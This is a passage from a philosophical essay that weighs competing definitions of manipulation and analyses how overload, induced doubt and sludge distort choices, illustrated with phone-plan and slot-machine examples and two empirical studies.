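Trust Me supports this conclusion only if the man manipulates the woman rather than just planning to. It is reasonable to say that he manipulates her into trusting him, though he never gets to use that trust. One could object that he only prepared a manipulation, like a burglar who befriends his neighbour to learn when she is out, but moves abroad without burgling her. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the man gets the woman's trust, while the burglar gets nothing he wanted from the house.

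But his good advice is probably not enough to make this manipulation. The woman presumably thinks he is honest by habit, or because he cares about her, and she is wrong. Gorin argues that she had good reason to trust him, since her only reason for distrust would have been the lie, and he never told it. That holds for the advice he gave her during those two months. But trusting someone usually also involves a belief about what he would be willing to do, and this man was willing to deceive her badly. A defender of the wide-purpose reading can therefore say that he subverted her capacities by leading her to a false belief about himself.

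The manipulation seems to disappear without the false belief. Suppose a phone customer uses 30 gigabytes a month, so plan B suits her. The seller tells her so and explains why. He adds that he earns a commission on plan B and would have recommended it even if it hadn't suited her. Like Gorin's manipulators, he cares only about whether his reasons persuade her, but few people would say he is manipulating her.

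Green's voters similarly lacked a fact about what they were voting for. The policies she talked about gave them good reason to vote for her, but they didn't know how much emissions mattered to her, and most of them would have counted that against her.

Gorin's cases still support a more modest conclusion, that a manipulator can offer good reasons and his target can reason well from them. But in those cases the influencer also hides something about what he is up to, and the good reasons help to conceal it. Gorin acknowledges that a full account has to separate the manipulative use of good reasons from the innocent use, and he leaves that to other work.

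### Reasoning well and choosing worse

The woman in Trust Me gets good advice, and Green's voters get policies they have reason to want. Correct information can also leave people worse off. Suppose a gambler has to pick one of two slot machines for the evening. She expects machine 1 to pay $1 a play on average and machine 2 to pay $2, and is equally unsure of both figures. The true averages are 50 cents for machine 1 and about 67 cents for machine 2. She is too optimistic about both, but she ranks them correctly, so she will choose machine 2 if nobody interferes.

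A man who wants her to play machine 1 now shows her a long, genuine record of results from machine 2. She lowers her estimate for machine 2 to the correct figure, 67 cents. Because she has learned nothing about machine 1, she still expects a dollar from it. She therefore chooses machine 1 and gets about 17 cents less per play than if she hadn't seen the record.

The record doesn't even have to be long. Suppose that single results vary about as much as her first estimate was uncertain. The standard rule for combining an estimate with new data then gives her estimate the same weight as one result. After *n* results that average two-thirds of a dollar, she expects machine 2 to pay

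(2 + 2*n*/3) ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars.

After three results this equals $1, so the machines look equally good to her. After four it is about 93 cents, and she prefers the worse machine.

If she could switch, she would soon discover the mistake, because three average plays on machine 1 would lower her estimate for it to about 63 cents. The trick is therefore most harmful when someone chooses once and cannot switch afterward, as with a long contract.

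The man seems to manipulate her if he does this on purpose. Yet everything he shows her is true, she knows more about the machines than before, and she makes no mistake in using the data. Both of Gorin's purpose-based readings can count this as subversion, since she wants to win money and ends up winning less. But subversion in this sense doesn't require any fault in her reasoning, which would have served her well if he had shown her records for both machines. She could have protected herself only by asking why he showed her just one, and she would have had no reason to ask if she thought he was being helpful.

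Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a more everyday version. A grocer puts snacks with a high profit margin by the entrance, and better snacks with a lower margin by the tills, at about the same price. The grocer knows that many shoppers take the first item that is good enough, a rule psychologists call satisficing. The rule is often sensible, since comparing every snack is rarely worth the trouble, and shoppers can drop it when they see a reason to. Many don't see one, so they take the worse snack.

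Parmer thinks these shoppers may be reasoning well, and that the grocer relies on this because he needs them to judge correctly that the first snack is good enough. The grocer's plan also works better the more the choice is truly theirs, because people have little interest in interrupting a motive they fully endorse. Parmer calls this manipulation and thinks it is wrong because of the control the grocer gains from his knowledge of psychology. In Parmer's terms, the grocer leaves the shoppers' ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other way.

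Parmer doesn't settle what that other way is, and without an answer it is hard to say why this grocer differs from any shopkeeper who puts his most profitable goods by the door. He also concedes that the layout complicates what the shoppers have reason to do, because once someone is holding an acceptable snack, walking back to exchange it for a slightly better one may not be worth the effort. The example also rests on a hypothesis about how people shop, and Parmer knew of no direct study of whether people's contrary reasons interrupt such habits. The slot machine case is stronger because we can see that the gambler has lost money without relying on a theory of autonomy.

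### Three accounts of damage to reasoning

Several philosophers still hold that manipulation is hostile to reason but deny that it has to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups together three such accounts, by Jason Hanna, Gorin and Massimo Renzo.

Hanna proposed in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational influence that worsens the target's deliberation. The last condition excludes harmless non-rational influences. If a shocking picture on a cigarette packet gets a smoker to take seriously a danger he had been ignoring, it has improved his deliberation, so it isn't manipulation in Hanna's sense.

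The condition that manipulation must use non-rational means is harder to defend, because James uses only arguments and the man at the slot machines uses only data. Hanna's qualification, "at least some types", allows for these cases, but someone who wants a full definition would still have to explain what they have in common with other cases of manipulation.

Gorin's own 2018 proposal is that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if it depends on what the target actually has reason to believe or do. We can test this by imagining that the facts were different. The friend with the two electricity bills would recommend the other supplier if the prices were reversed, but the phone seller who pushes plan B on a light user would push it whatever she needed. Because the failure must be deliberate, the definition excludes the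 seller's honestly mistaken colleague, who doesn't intend his advice to fail to track his customer's reasons.

In Trust Me, the man gives the woman sound advice because only sound advice will earn her trust. If different advice had been right for her, he would have given her that, so his advice does track her reasons. But his influence doesn't track whether she has reason to trust him, because he would have worked just as hard to earn her trust if he had been planning to ruin her. So to apply Gorin's definition, we first have to identify the belief or action that the influencer is really aiming at.

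The definition also seems to count some people as manipulators when they aren't. A defence lawyer argues for acquittal whether or not the evidence supports it. Her influence doesn't depend on what the jury has reason to believe, and she knows this. Perhaps she isn't manipulating the jurors because they know her role, or because the trial as a whole responds to reasons, since the prosecutor argues the other side. Both replies are plausible, but they rely on facts about the setting and the jurors' knowledge that the definition doesn't include.

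Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason, so manipulation can also lead to a good decision. Suppose a man should see a doctor about a lump, and his sister gets him to go by making him feel guilty about an old quarrel. He does what he has reason to do, but he does it out of guilt rather than because of the lump.

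Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's agency rather than disable it. The target's own reasoning helps bring about what the manipulator wants, and Renzo thinks this is why manipulation is a special way of using someone as a means. His account fits Election well, since Jones needs voters who can draw inferences. It also fits the gambler, because the man uses her effort to find the better machine to get her to choose the worse one.

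Renzo's account fits subliminal advertising less well. A flashed product name, if it worked, would bypass the buyer's capacity to respond to reasons rather than exploit it. Renzo could reply that the flashed name only gives her an inclination, which she then acts on as if it were her own preference, so her agency is still involved. That may be true of a shopper who stops to think about what she wants, but it is less convincing for one who reaches for the product without thinking.

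Renzo's account and Gorin's lead to different verdicts on the Global Warming case. As Gorin describes it, Green's voters do what they have good reason to do, and for those reasons. If that description is complete, the voters don't fail in either of the ways Renzo identifies, so on Renzo's account Green hasn't manipulated them. To agree with Gorin that she has, Renzo would have to say that the voters also had a reason to vote against Green and that she kept them from responding to it.

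### Which reasons count

Whether they had such a reason depends on what we mean by a reason, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for all three accounts. Philosophers distinguish the reasons a person thinks she has from the reasons she really has, and prudential reasons from moral ones. Anyone who defines manipulation as interference with people's response to reasons has to say which reasons they mean.

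We could count only a person's reasons as she sees them, or only the reasons there really are, but neither option works in every case. On the first, James doesn't count as interfering with Jacques, because he gives him a decisive reason to die and helps him act on it. On the second, the difficulty is that Irving manipulates Tonya into doing what she has most reason to do, morally speaking, when he frightens her into revealing where the bomb is. Renzo can answer that Tonya does the right thing for the wrong reason, since she acts from fear and not out of concern for the people she would have killed. But this answer depends on why she acts, and not only on whether she ends up doing what she has reason to do.

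The best reply is probably to define the target's reasons as what her own values would support if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned properly from them. By this standard, the gambler should play machine 2, the light user in the phone shop should take plan A, and Ms Jackson should keep asking for her treatment. Tonya's values favour silence, so Irving leads her away from her reasons by frightening her. Many of Green's voters disliked the policies she cared about most, so they had a reason to oppose her, which supports Gorin's verdict.

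The case of Jacques remains difficult. If his conviction that life is meaningless without God is a factual mistake, the standard corrects it, and James has exploited an error. If it is one of his values, the standard leaves it in place, and James, if there is no God, has told him something true and relevant. One could accept that James has done something terrible that isn't manipulation. But many people will find it hard to believe that James is not a manipulator, and the line between a mistaken belief and a value is too unclear to settle the matter.

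Correcting for the facts causes a different problem when the influencer is wrong about them. Suppose the phone seller thinks plan A suits his customer, but he quotes the price per gigabyte to mislead her into taking plan B, and she takes it. Neither of them knows that she is about to lose her home internet connection and will need 35 gigabytes a month. Plan B is therefore the right plan for her, and the price per gigabyte is a good reason to choose it. Hanna, who according to the encyclopedia entry favours an objective test of whether a reason is bad, would have difficulty calling this manipulation. But the seller tried to mislead her in the same way as before, and she got the right plan only by luck. His belief about her reasons seems to be what makes him a manipulator here, even though it was false.

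## Defining manipulation by mistakes, by the influencer's attitude, or not at all

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposes a definition of manipulation that depends on the influencer's own beliefs, even when they are false. Noggle pictures a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and the manipulator tries to move it away from the setting he thinks is ideal for that person.

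### Falling short of an ideal

Ideally, people's beliefs are true, and they attend to those relevant to the decision. Their desires match their judgement of what they have most reason to do. Their emotions suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Noggle gives examples of manipulation through beliefs, desires and emotions. Iago feeds Othello red herrings about Desdemona. B. F. Skinner's students, so the story goes, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. He ended up lecturing from the hallway because of a desire that matched no reason he thought he had. Hansel sulks so that Gretel will agree to Chinese food, although they have agreed to take turns choosing and it is her turn. She already knows what he prefers, but he wants her to give his preference more weight than she should.

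On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction, not its method. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves is offering what Noggle calls counsel. The same description would be manipulation if the speaker wanted the listener too upset to ask where the donations go. The account can therefore handle graphic smoking warnings and appeals to the Golden Rule, which are a problem for definitions of manipulation as non-rational influence.

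Philosophers call this a trickery account because the manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind, which need not be a false belief. The example that best supports it is Othello, who ends up with false beliefs, baseless suspicions and a jealousy that would be fitting only if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

Noggle has two reasons for using the influencer's own view of the ideals. It keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar asserts what he disbelieves, whether or not it is false. It also means that people can tell when they are breaking a rule against manipulation. A drawback is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. The philosopher Gillian Brock objected that, on this view, a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion isn't manipulating anyone either. Noggle accepts this and compares the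 advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat and isn't lying, because he believes it. But an advertiser who sincerely thinks a car is excellent may also know that the models draped over it are irrelevant to whether anyone should buy it. He is then directing attention to something he thinks irrelevant, so by Noggle's own standard he is manipulating.

In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill thinks this definition is almost right but too broad. She compares two fictional scenes with George W. Bush. In one, his vice-president flatters his image of himself as a cowboy who makes tough decisions, and he approves the torture of prisoners. In the other, an adviser tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and he approves it for that reason. Bush falls short of some ideal both times, but only the first scene seems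 to her like manipulation, because the adviser merely appeals to his self-interest. She adds that the target must fall short in ways that are typically not in the target's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. Because of the word "typically", the definition still covers a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, since giving in to flirtation often isn't in a person's interest, even though taking the medicine is in his.

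The amendment is doubtful. Suppose a man's aunt inflames his resentment of his sister until he cheats his sister out of an inheritance. He ends up richer, yet his aunt seems to have manipulated him. Barnhill could reply that resentment typically does people more harm than good, which is probably true, but that isn't why the case looks like manipulation.

Barnhill's draft also differs from the definition she published in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The draft requires the influence to be intentional and refers to the manipulator's ideals. The 2014 definition does neither, so read literally, it counts the honestly mistaken phone seller as a manipulator. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

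All three of the phone seller's methods are manipulation on a trickery account, provided he knows that plan A suits his customer better. The flashed name, if it works, gives her a desire for plan B that none of her beliefs about the plans support. The price per gigabyte is true but irrelevant to someone who uses 6 gigabytes. The free calls from abroad are relevant, but he wants her to give them more weight than he thinks they deserve. If he has never bothered to work out which plan suits her, however, his remark about the calls isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 definition, because he has no ideal in mind to lead her away from.

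### Pressure

The hardest cases for trickery accounts are manipulators who don't seem to trick anyone. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook named Mark who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She needn't have any false beliefs about the lunch or Mark.

Cases like this suggest that manipulation is a kind of pressure. Rational persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation lies between them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on such a spectrum of force. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver distinguished it from coercion by the strength of the incentive. A coercive incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it.

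Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives a good argument that open manipulation isn't always coercion. Some theorists classify it all as coercion, on the grounds that someone who sees what is going on and still gives in must have been unable to resist. Cohen points out that drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know why, and the personal attention still influences what they prescribe, but it would be absurd to say the companies coerce them. He adds that if open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape blame just by proving that someone had openly seduced him.

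Like trickery, pressure fails as a complete definition of manipulation. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and none of the seller's three methods pressures the phone customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

It is puzzling, then, that people use the same word for Iago's insinuations and a teenager's nagging. One response is to join the two accounts with an "or", roughly as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers far more cases than either half does alone, but it leaves open what the two halves have in common. Patricia Greenspan suggests instead that manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion. Many manipulators do use both, for example by exaggerating how much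 someone's friends will disapprove of her, but a friend can also apply peer pressure without exaggerating anything.

### Giving in as a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, proposes that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, which means against her own judgement about what she has most reason to do. Suppose a mother has decided that a new phone for her son would be a waste of money. After a week of nagging she still thinks so, but she buys it to get a quiet evening. Her mistake is in what she chooses, not in what she believes. On this account, trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake.

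In his 2025 book, Noggle develops this into what he calls the Mistake Account. He draws on people's tendency to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser is available immediately, which fits the quiet evening well. He already had part of this idea in 1996, when he counted temptation as manipulation because it makes someone's strongest desire diverge from her judgement. The book extends this explanation to nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

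That step is questionable because people sometimes give in to pressure for good reasons. Shlomo Cohen doubts it in his 2025 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a case he borrowed from Barnhill for his 2023 article illustrates the problem. Two parents are discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out to the children to ask who would like to go camping, and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them, and agrees. Cohen counts this as a paradigm of manipulation by social pressure, but the reluctant parent shows no weakness of will.

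Noggle can reply that the eager parent has changed the other person's situation and not their mind, much as Smith changed the admitting officer's situation by climbing the water tower. In 1996 Noggle hesitated to call such cases manipulation and preferred "maneuvering", comparing the difference to the one between herding cattle and riding a horse. Barnhill also sets the camping trip aside as manipulation of a situation, because the trip makes the influencer's desired response the ideal one.

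This reply is principled, but it also applies to a lot of nagging, which changes the situation by making refusal unpleasant. By this reasoning, the son has only manoeuvred his mother if she gives in because she judges a month of peace to be worth the price of a phone, but he has manipulated her if she gives in while thinking she should hold out. He does the same thing in both cases and may not know which one he is in, and most people would probably call both manipulation. So akrasia plausibly explains how some pressure works, but it doesn't seem to be what makes pressure manipulative.

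The Mistake Account does better with the phone shop. The flashed name leaves the customer inclined towards plan B without a reason, the misleading frame gives her a false idea of what she will pay, and the remark about calls from abroad works only if she overrates their importance. The account can also cover a fourth tactic, in which the seller sighs, looks at his watch and mentions how long he has spent with her. She takes plan B out of embarrassment, though she still thinks plan A is better.

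A heavy user would make no mistake in choosing plan B, even if calls from abroad decided her choice. If the seller thinks so too, he isn't manipulating her, however little he cares about her needs. Some philosophers, however, think that whether he is manipulating her depends on whether he cares.

### Manipulativeness as a vice

Marcia Baron (2003) describes manipulativeness as a vice of character. Following Aristotle, who saw many virtues as lying between two opposite vices, she considers it a vice of excess, in which a person tries to influence others too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time, with the wrong people or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is influencing others too little, as when someone keeps useful advice to himself or lets a drunken friend drive home.

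This view can explain what Iago and the nagging teenager have in common, since both go too far in managing other people. But so do a robber with a gun and a man who keeps offering sound arguments to a neighbour who has asked him to stop, and neither is a manipulator. A vice is also a settled trait, but someone who is normally straightforward can manipulate a friend once.

In the phone shop, the flashed name and the misleading frame are excessive ways of influencing the customer. The remark about calls from abroad is harder to classify, because customers expect a seller to promote his products and one true remark is hardly excessive. If it is a fault on Baron's view, the fault must lie in the seller's purpose, which is to earn a commission at the customer's expense.

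### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the person they are influencing. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) speaks of indifference instead, and defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal but whose means aren't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Gorin requires a deliberate failure to track reasons, but Klenk's account allows that people sometimes manipulate without meaning to, for example by guilt-tripping others out of habit.

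Klenk supports the view with cases that trickery accounts seem to get wrong. In one, a school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager's aim is for them to eat salad, and Klenk argues that if they choose it for a poor reason, this is a side effect. In another, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. It would be circular to say that she gets her voters to break a norm against acting on insincere influence, because manipulating people would then mean getting them to break a norm against being manipulated.

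The second case is weaker than it looks, because the voters presumably believe falsely that the politician cares about the environment. A false belief clearly falls short of an ideal, so a trickery theorist doesn't need the circular norm to explain the case. The cafeteria is a better counterexample if it is manipulation, but whether it is remains one of the most disputed questions in the debate about nudges.

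On Klenk's view, the seller who mentions free calls from abroad is manipulating his customer because he cares only whether the reason he gives her works, even if he has never asked himself which plan suits her. The first two methods are manipulation for the same reason, since he didn't choose either of them in order to show her anything about the plans. His honest colleague is not a manipulator, because he quotes the price per gigabyte in the belief that it is a reason to buy.

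The main difficulty is that people influence each other all the time without trying to reveal reasons. The job applicant in his good suit isn't trying to reveal any, and neither is someone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way, which Barnhill says needn't be manipulation.

It is also unclear what counts as choosing a method in order to reveal reasons. The seller who admits that he earns a commission and explains why plan B suits a heavy user shows his customer good reasons because he hopes they will make the sale. In one sense, then, he does choose his method for its power to reveal reasons. If this is enough to show that he isn't a manipulator, it also shows that the politician who doesn't care about the environment isn't one, and Klenk wants to say the politician is. If it isn't enough, Klenk's view has the same trouble with defence lawyers as Gorin's.

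### Doing without a definition

Because proposed definitions of manipulation face so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that it has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is combinatorially vague, meaning that various conditions affect whether the word applies, but nobody can say exactly which combinations of them are necessary or sufficient. Her list of sixteen conditions includes shrewdness, subtlety, ulterior motives, pressure, the omission of information and the inhibition of rational deliberation. Barnhill finds the idea tempting and says, jokingly, that she will fall back on it once her audience has raised enough counterexamples to her own account.

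Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view in more detail. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies to a case according to how closely the case resembles the clearest examples. A metaphor of operating someone like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification", unites the cluster. Noggle uses the similar image of levers to introduce a definition that doesn't depend on it, whereas Cohen treats the metaphor as part of the concept.

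According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's features of manipulation include an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way, getting into her head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, effects she doesn't want, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. Many of these come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same act. For example, a friend who points out the cheaper of two electricity bills may also use a warm tone of voice, and it would be hard to say whether the information or the tone did the persuading.

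On this view, the flashed name is a near-perfect example of manipulation, because it has nearly every feature on the list. The misleading frame has several, but it is less hidden and less surprising in a shop. The remark about calls from abroad is a weaker example still. The customer can see what the seller is doing and expects it of him, though he is trying to push her towards a plan that suits her less well. This ordering seems right, and it explains why people would disagree most about the third method. But the list doesn't settle how much each feature counts. Two people could accept all of Cohen's features and still disagree about the seller, if one cares mostly about transparency and the other mostly about unwanted effects.

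The cluster account also makes manipulation very common. Cohen includes non-rational ways of calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. The applicant's suit is therefore no problem for the account, since it can be both faintly manipulative and harmless. But calling something manipulation then does little to show that anyone should object to it.

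Other philosophers leave open whether manipulation can be defined and argue that ethics can often proceed without a definition. Sophie Gibert holds that people can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. In later work, from 2022, Barnhill recommends identifying the particular feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable. Sunstein similarly thinks an approximate definition is good enough for law if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

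Barnhill's advice works well in the phone shop. The customer can complain that she had no chance to notice the flashed name, that the price per gigabyte misled her about her own bill, and that the seller used her holiday to sell her the wrong plan while she relied on his advice. She can make each complaint without using the word "manipulation", and each suggests a different remedy. Barnhill's advice is less useful when a contract or a code of conduct forbids manipulation by name, because someone then has to decide whether a true remark about a holiday breaks the rule.

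## How complexity and induced doubt change a decision

The customer who took plan B after receiving forty accurate pages has a harder complaint to state than the others. Whether or not the seller manipulated her, her complaint must be about how the pages and the recommendation affected her choice.

### From too much material to a choice

Kahneman describes attention as limited. To compare two phone plans, a customer has to work out what the first would cost her in a typical month and remember that figure while she works out the second. She can do this easily if the terms fit on one clear page. The seller can overload her attention by adding material, such as thirty pages on charges she will never pay. He can also make the comparison harder without adding much, such as by giving plan A's discount as a percentage and plan B's as a number of free months. Or he can add doubt by remarking that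 most people misjudge how much data they use.

At some point the comparison fails. She loses a subtotal, counts a charge twice, or no longer trusts the answer she reached. She can then end up in one of four ways:

- **Random error.** She finishes the comparison but gets it wrong, and is as likely to overrate one plan as the other.
- **One conspicuous feature.** She drops most of the material and decides on something easy to compare, such as 40 gigabytes against 10.
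- **Deference.** She takes the plan that the shop recommends.
- **No decision.** She goes home and keeps the plan she has.

Random errors by buyers help whoever sells the worse product, because buyers who compared correctly would hardly ever choose it. Whoever controls a conspicuous feature or a recommendation benefits when it steers buyers' choices. If a buyer makes no decision, the benefit goes to whoever profits from the status quo, which may be a rival company.

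Giving up can be a sensible choice for her. Suppose two more hours with the tables would save her $4 a month on a one-year contract, or $48 in total. She doesn't know in advance that the saving is even that large. A seller who understands this can make the comparison take slightly more effort than it seems to be worth.

### Overload, induced struggle and sludge

In an overload, the target can't find the answer in the material, although it is there. Induced struggle deliberately prolongs a person's deliberation with doubts or conflicts, so that she gives up, defers or keeps the status quo. Suppose a man has nearly decided to move his pension out of a fund with high charges. The fund's adviser asks whether this is a good moment to sell, reminds him that charges aren't everything, and sends him an article that disputes the last one he read. Each point is short and easy to follow, but the man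 keeps deliberating and leaves his money in the fund. A 1969 internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described a similar strategy with the words "Doubt is our product"; smokers who are waiting for scientists to agree usually keep smoking.

Sludge is friction added to a process to discourage people from doing something. A gym that lets people join online but accepts cancellations only by post is using sludge. A member may have quickly decided to cancel, and the friction affects only whether she carries out that decision.

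One way to tell the three apart is to imagine a knowledgeable friend giving the target the right answer in one sentence. This would defeat the overload in the phone shop, because the customer would hear that plan A is cheaper for her and take it. It would not reduce the sludge, because the gym member would still have to write her letter. It might not work against induced struggle, because the adviser can cast doubt on the friend too, and the man would then also worry about whether the friend's answer is right.

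Sludge, overload and induced doubt often occur together. A cancellation form with sixty confusing questions is both sludge and overload. A long document full of qualifications can leave a reader unable to add up the costs and unsure whether the costs are what matters.

### Confusion and the feeling of clarity

People seldom think a practical question through completely, so they need a rough way to tell when they have thought enough. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, suggests that they often take a feeling of confusion as a sign that they should keep thinking, and a feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop. The feeling of clarity usually accompanies understanding, but it can occur without it. Someone who can produce the feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws in what he is offering.

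Nguyen adds that this works even better if the manipulator also makes something else confusing, because people then inspect the confusing thing instead of the clear one. He compares it to stage magic, in which the magician makes the hand performing the trick look boring and draws attention to the other hand.

The phone seller instead confuses the customer about the choice she has to make, then offers her something clear. Nguyen doesn't discuss this sequence, but his idea extends to it. The forty pages leave her with a nagging feeling that she should keep thinking, and "we recommend plan B" relieves it. If she takes the relief as a sign that she has thought enough, she stops, although she knows no more about her future bills than she did before the recommendation.

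The seller could strengthen the effect by adding that plan B is "for people who travel". According to Nguyen, people who understand something can easily sort its parts, explain them and tell others about them, and a manipulator will try to imitate that ease. The slogan gives the customer a simple way to sort the roaming tables and a reason she can repeat to her husband, but no information about what she will pay.

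The evidence for this is indirect. Nguyen cites research in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or in a legible typeface, and more readily rejected ideas that were difficult to process. He grants that it may seem implausible for anyone to end an important inquiry just because something was easy to read, so he puts more weight on the fuller feeling of understanding. He also presents his main claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Extending it to the phone shop is even more speculative. The customer may follow the recommendation because shops usually know their products, which is an ordinary reason even if it misleads her here.

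A manipulator can also use the same signals in the opposite way, by inducing struggle. Whereas the phone seller needs his customer to stop thinking at a moment that suits him, the pension adviser needs the man to keep thinking, and so makes sure he never feels clear about the choice. The adviser doesn't have to recommend anything, because the man will stay with the status quo while he is undecided, which is the outcome the adviser wants.

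### An illustration with two plans

An invented example shows how much a steer adds. Suppose two plans are equally good for a buyer except that, with every charge included, plan A costs $30 a month and plan B costs $34. She estimates both costs and picks the plan that looks cheaper. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of *s* dollars, where a larger *s* represents more confusing material.

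She picks B when her errors make it look at least $4 better than it is in comparison with A. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so the probability of this is

Φ(−4 ÷ (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With *s* = 1 the probability is about 0.2 per cent. It rises to 24 per cent with *s* = 4 and to 41 per cent with *s* = 12. However large *s* becomes, it never passes one half, because a completely confused buyer is only guessing.

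Now suppose that buyers also see a recommendation of plan B, and that half of them give up comparing and follow it. With *s* = 4, B's share is 50 per cent plus half of 24 per cent, or 62 per cent. If those buyers had tossed a coin instead, B's share would have been 37 per cent.

A third version has no recommendation, but the buyers completely overlook a $6 fee included in plan B's cost. B then appears to cost $28, and with *s* = 1, 92 per cent of buyers choose it.

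| Size of error (*s*) | Buyers compare unaided | Half follow a recommendation of B | Buyers overlook a $6 fee in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2% | 50% | 92% |
| $4 | 24% | 62% | 64% |
| $12 | 41% | 70% | 55% |

Unbiased confusion, then, can win a majority for the worse of two plans only with a recommendation, whereas a hidden fee can do so without one. When plan B is recommended, its share grows as the material becomes more confusing, because the buyers who still compare make more mistakes. But more confusing material reduces the share of a plan with a hidden fee, because buyers who are guessing no longer notice its apparently low price. A seller who hides a fee therefore wants the rest of his price list to be as clear as possible, which fits Nguyen's account of clarity as a cover.

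The illustration leaves out two things that favour the seller. First, he may not need a majority. If he earns nothing on plan A, a rise from 0.2 to 24 per cent increases his commissions a hundredfold. Second, the limit of one half applies only because there are two plans. With one good plan and nine equally bad ones, buyers who guess will pick a bad one nine times out of ten, even without a recommendation.

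A real case resembles this, though nobody seems to have designed it to confuse people. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American firm chose from a large menu. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. Most employees chose a dominated plan, one that was worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Their extra spending equalled 24 per cent of their chosen plans' premiums.

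### Complex reports of a single number

A standard argument in economics is that deliberate complexity should not benefit those who use it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this with 294 participants at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender couldn't lie about the number but could choose the report's length. A report of length 1 was just the number, while one of length 20 was twenty integers between −10 and 10 that added up to it. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

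In this argument, a sender with a 10 wants the receiver to know it, so he reports it simply. A complex report then can't come from a 10, so a sender with a 9 would also rather be clear, and so on downwards. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to lose by being complex, so everyone can infer that a complex report means a 1.

The participants behaved differently. Senders mostly chose short reports when the number was 9 or 10, but when it was 1 or 2, over 72 per cent of their reports had a length of at least 15. They also used many long reports for middling numbers, which raised their payoffs because receivers guessed too high. When the secret number was 2, the average guess was almost 3. By Jin and colleagues' measure, receivers' payoffs were 30 to 33 per cent lower than they would have been if everyone had followed the standard argument. These patterns persisted through 30 rounds, even though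 the players learned the true number after each one.

Some of the overestimation at the bottom of the scale arises because any mistake about a 1, the lowest possible guess, has to be upwards. But receivers also overestimated middling numbers in long reports, where they could err in either direction. Complexity here moved guesses in the direction the senders wanted, as well as adding noise.

When Jin and colleagues asked receivers afterwards, most knew that complexity was bad news. On average, they estimated the number behind the longest reports at 2.5, when it was really 3.6, but their guesses for such reports during the game had averaged 4.2. Only about one participant in eight was naive, meaning they believed that these numbers were higher than they were. About a third overestimated how well they had done on a test of adding twenty numbers. A statistical model that combined naivety with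 overconfidence reproduced the pattern of guesses better than one based on naivety alone.

Someone can be suspicious of long reports in general and still trust her own reading of the one in front of her. If a receiver hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7, she should realize that senders with a 7 rarely write long reports, so her sum is probably wrong. The phone customer may likewise be cynical about tariff tables and still believe the total she has just worked out. The comparison is limited because participants weren't paid for stating their beliefs accurately, and adding integers is simpler than reading a contract.

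### Prices in many parts

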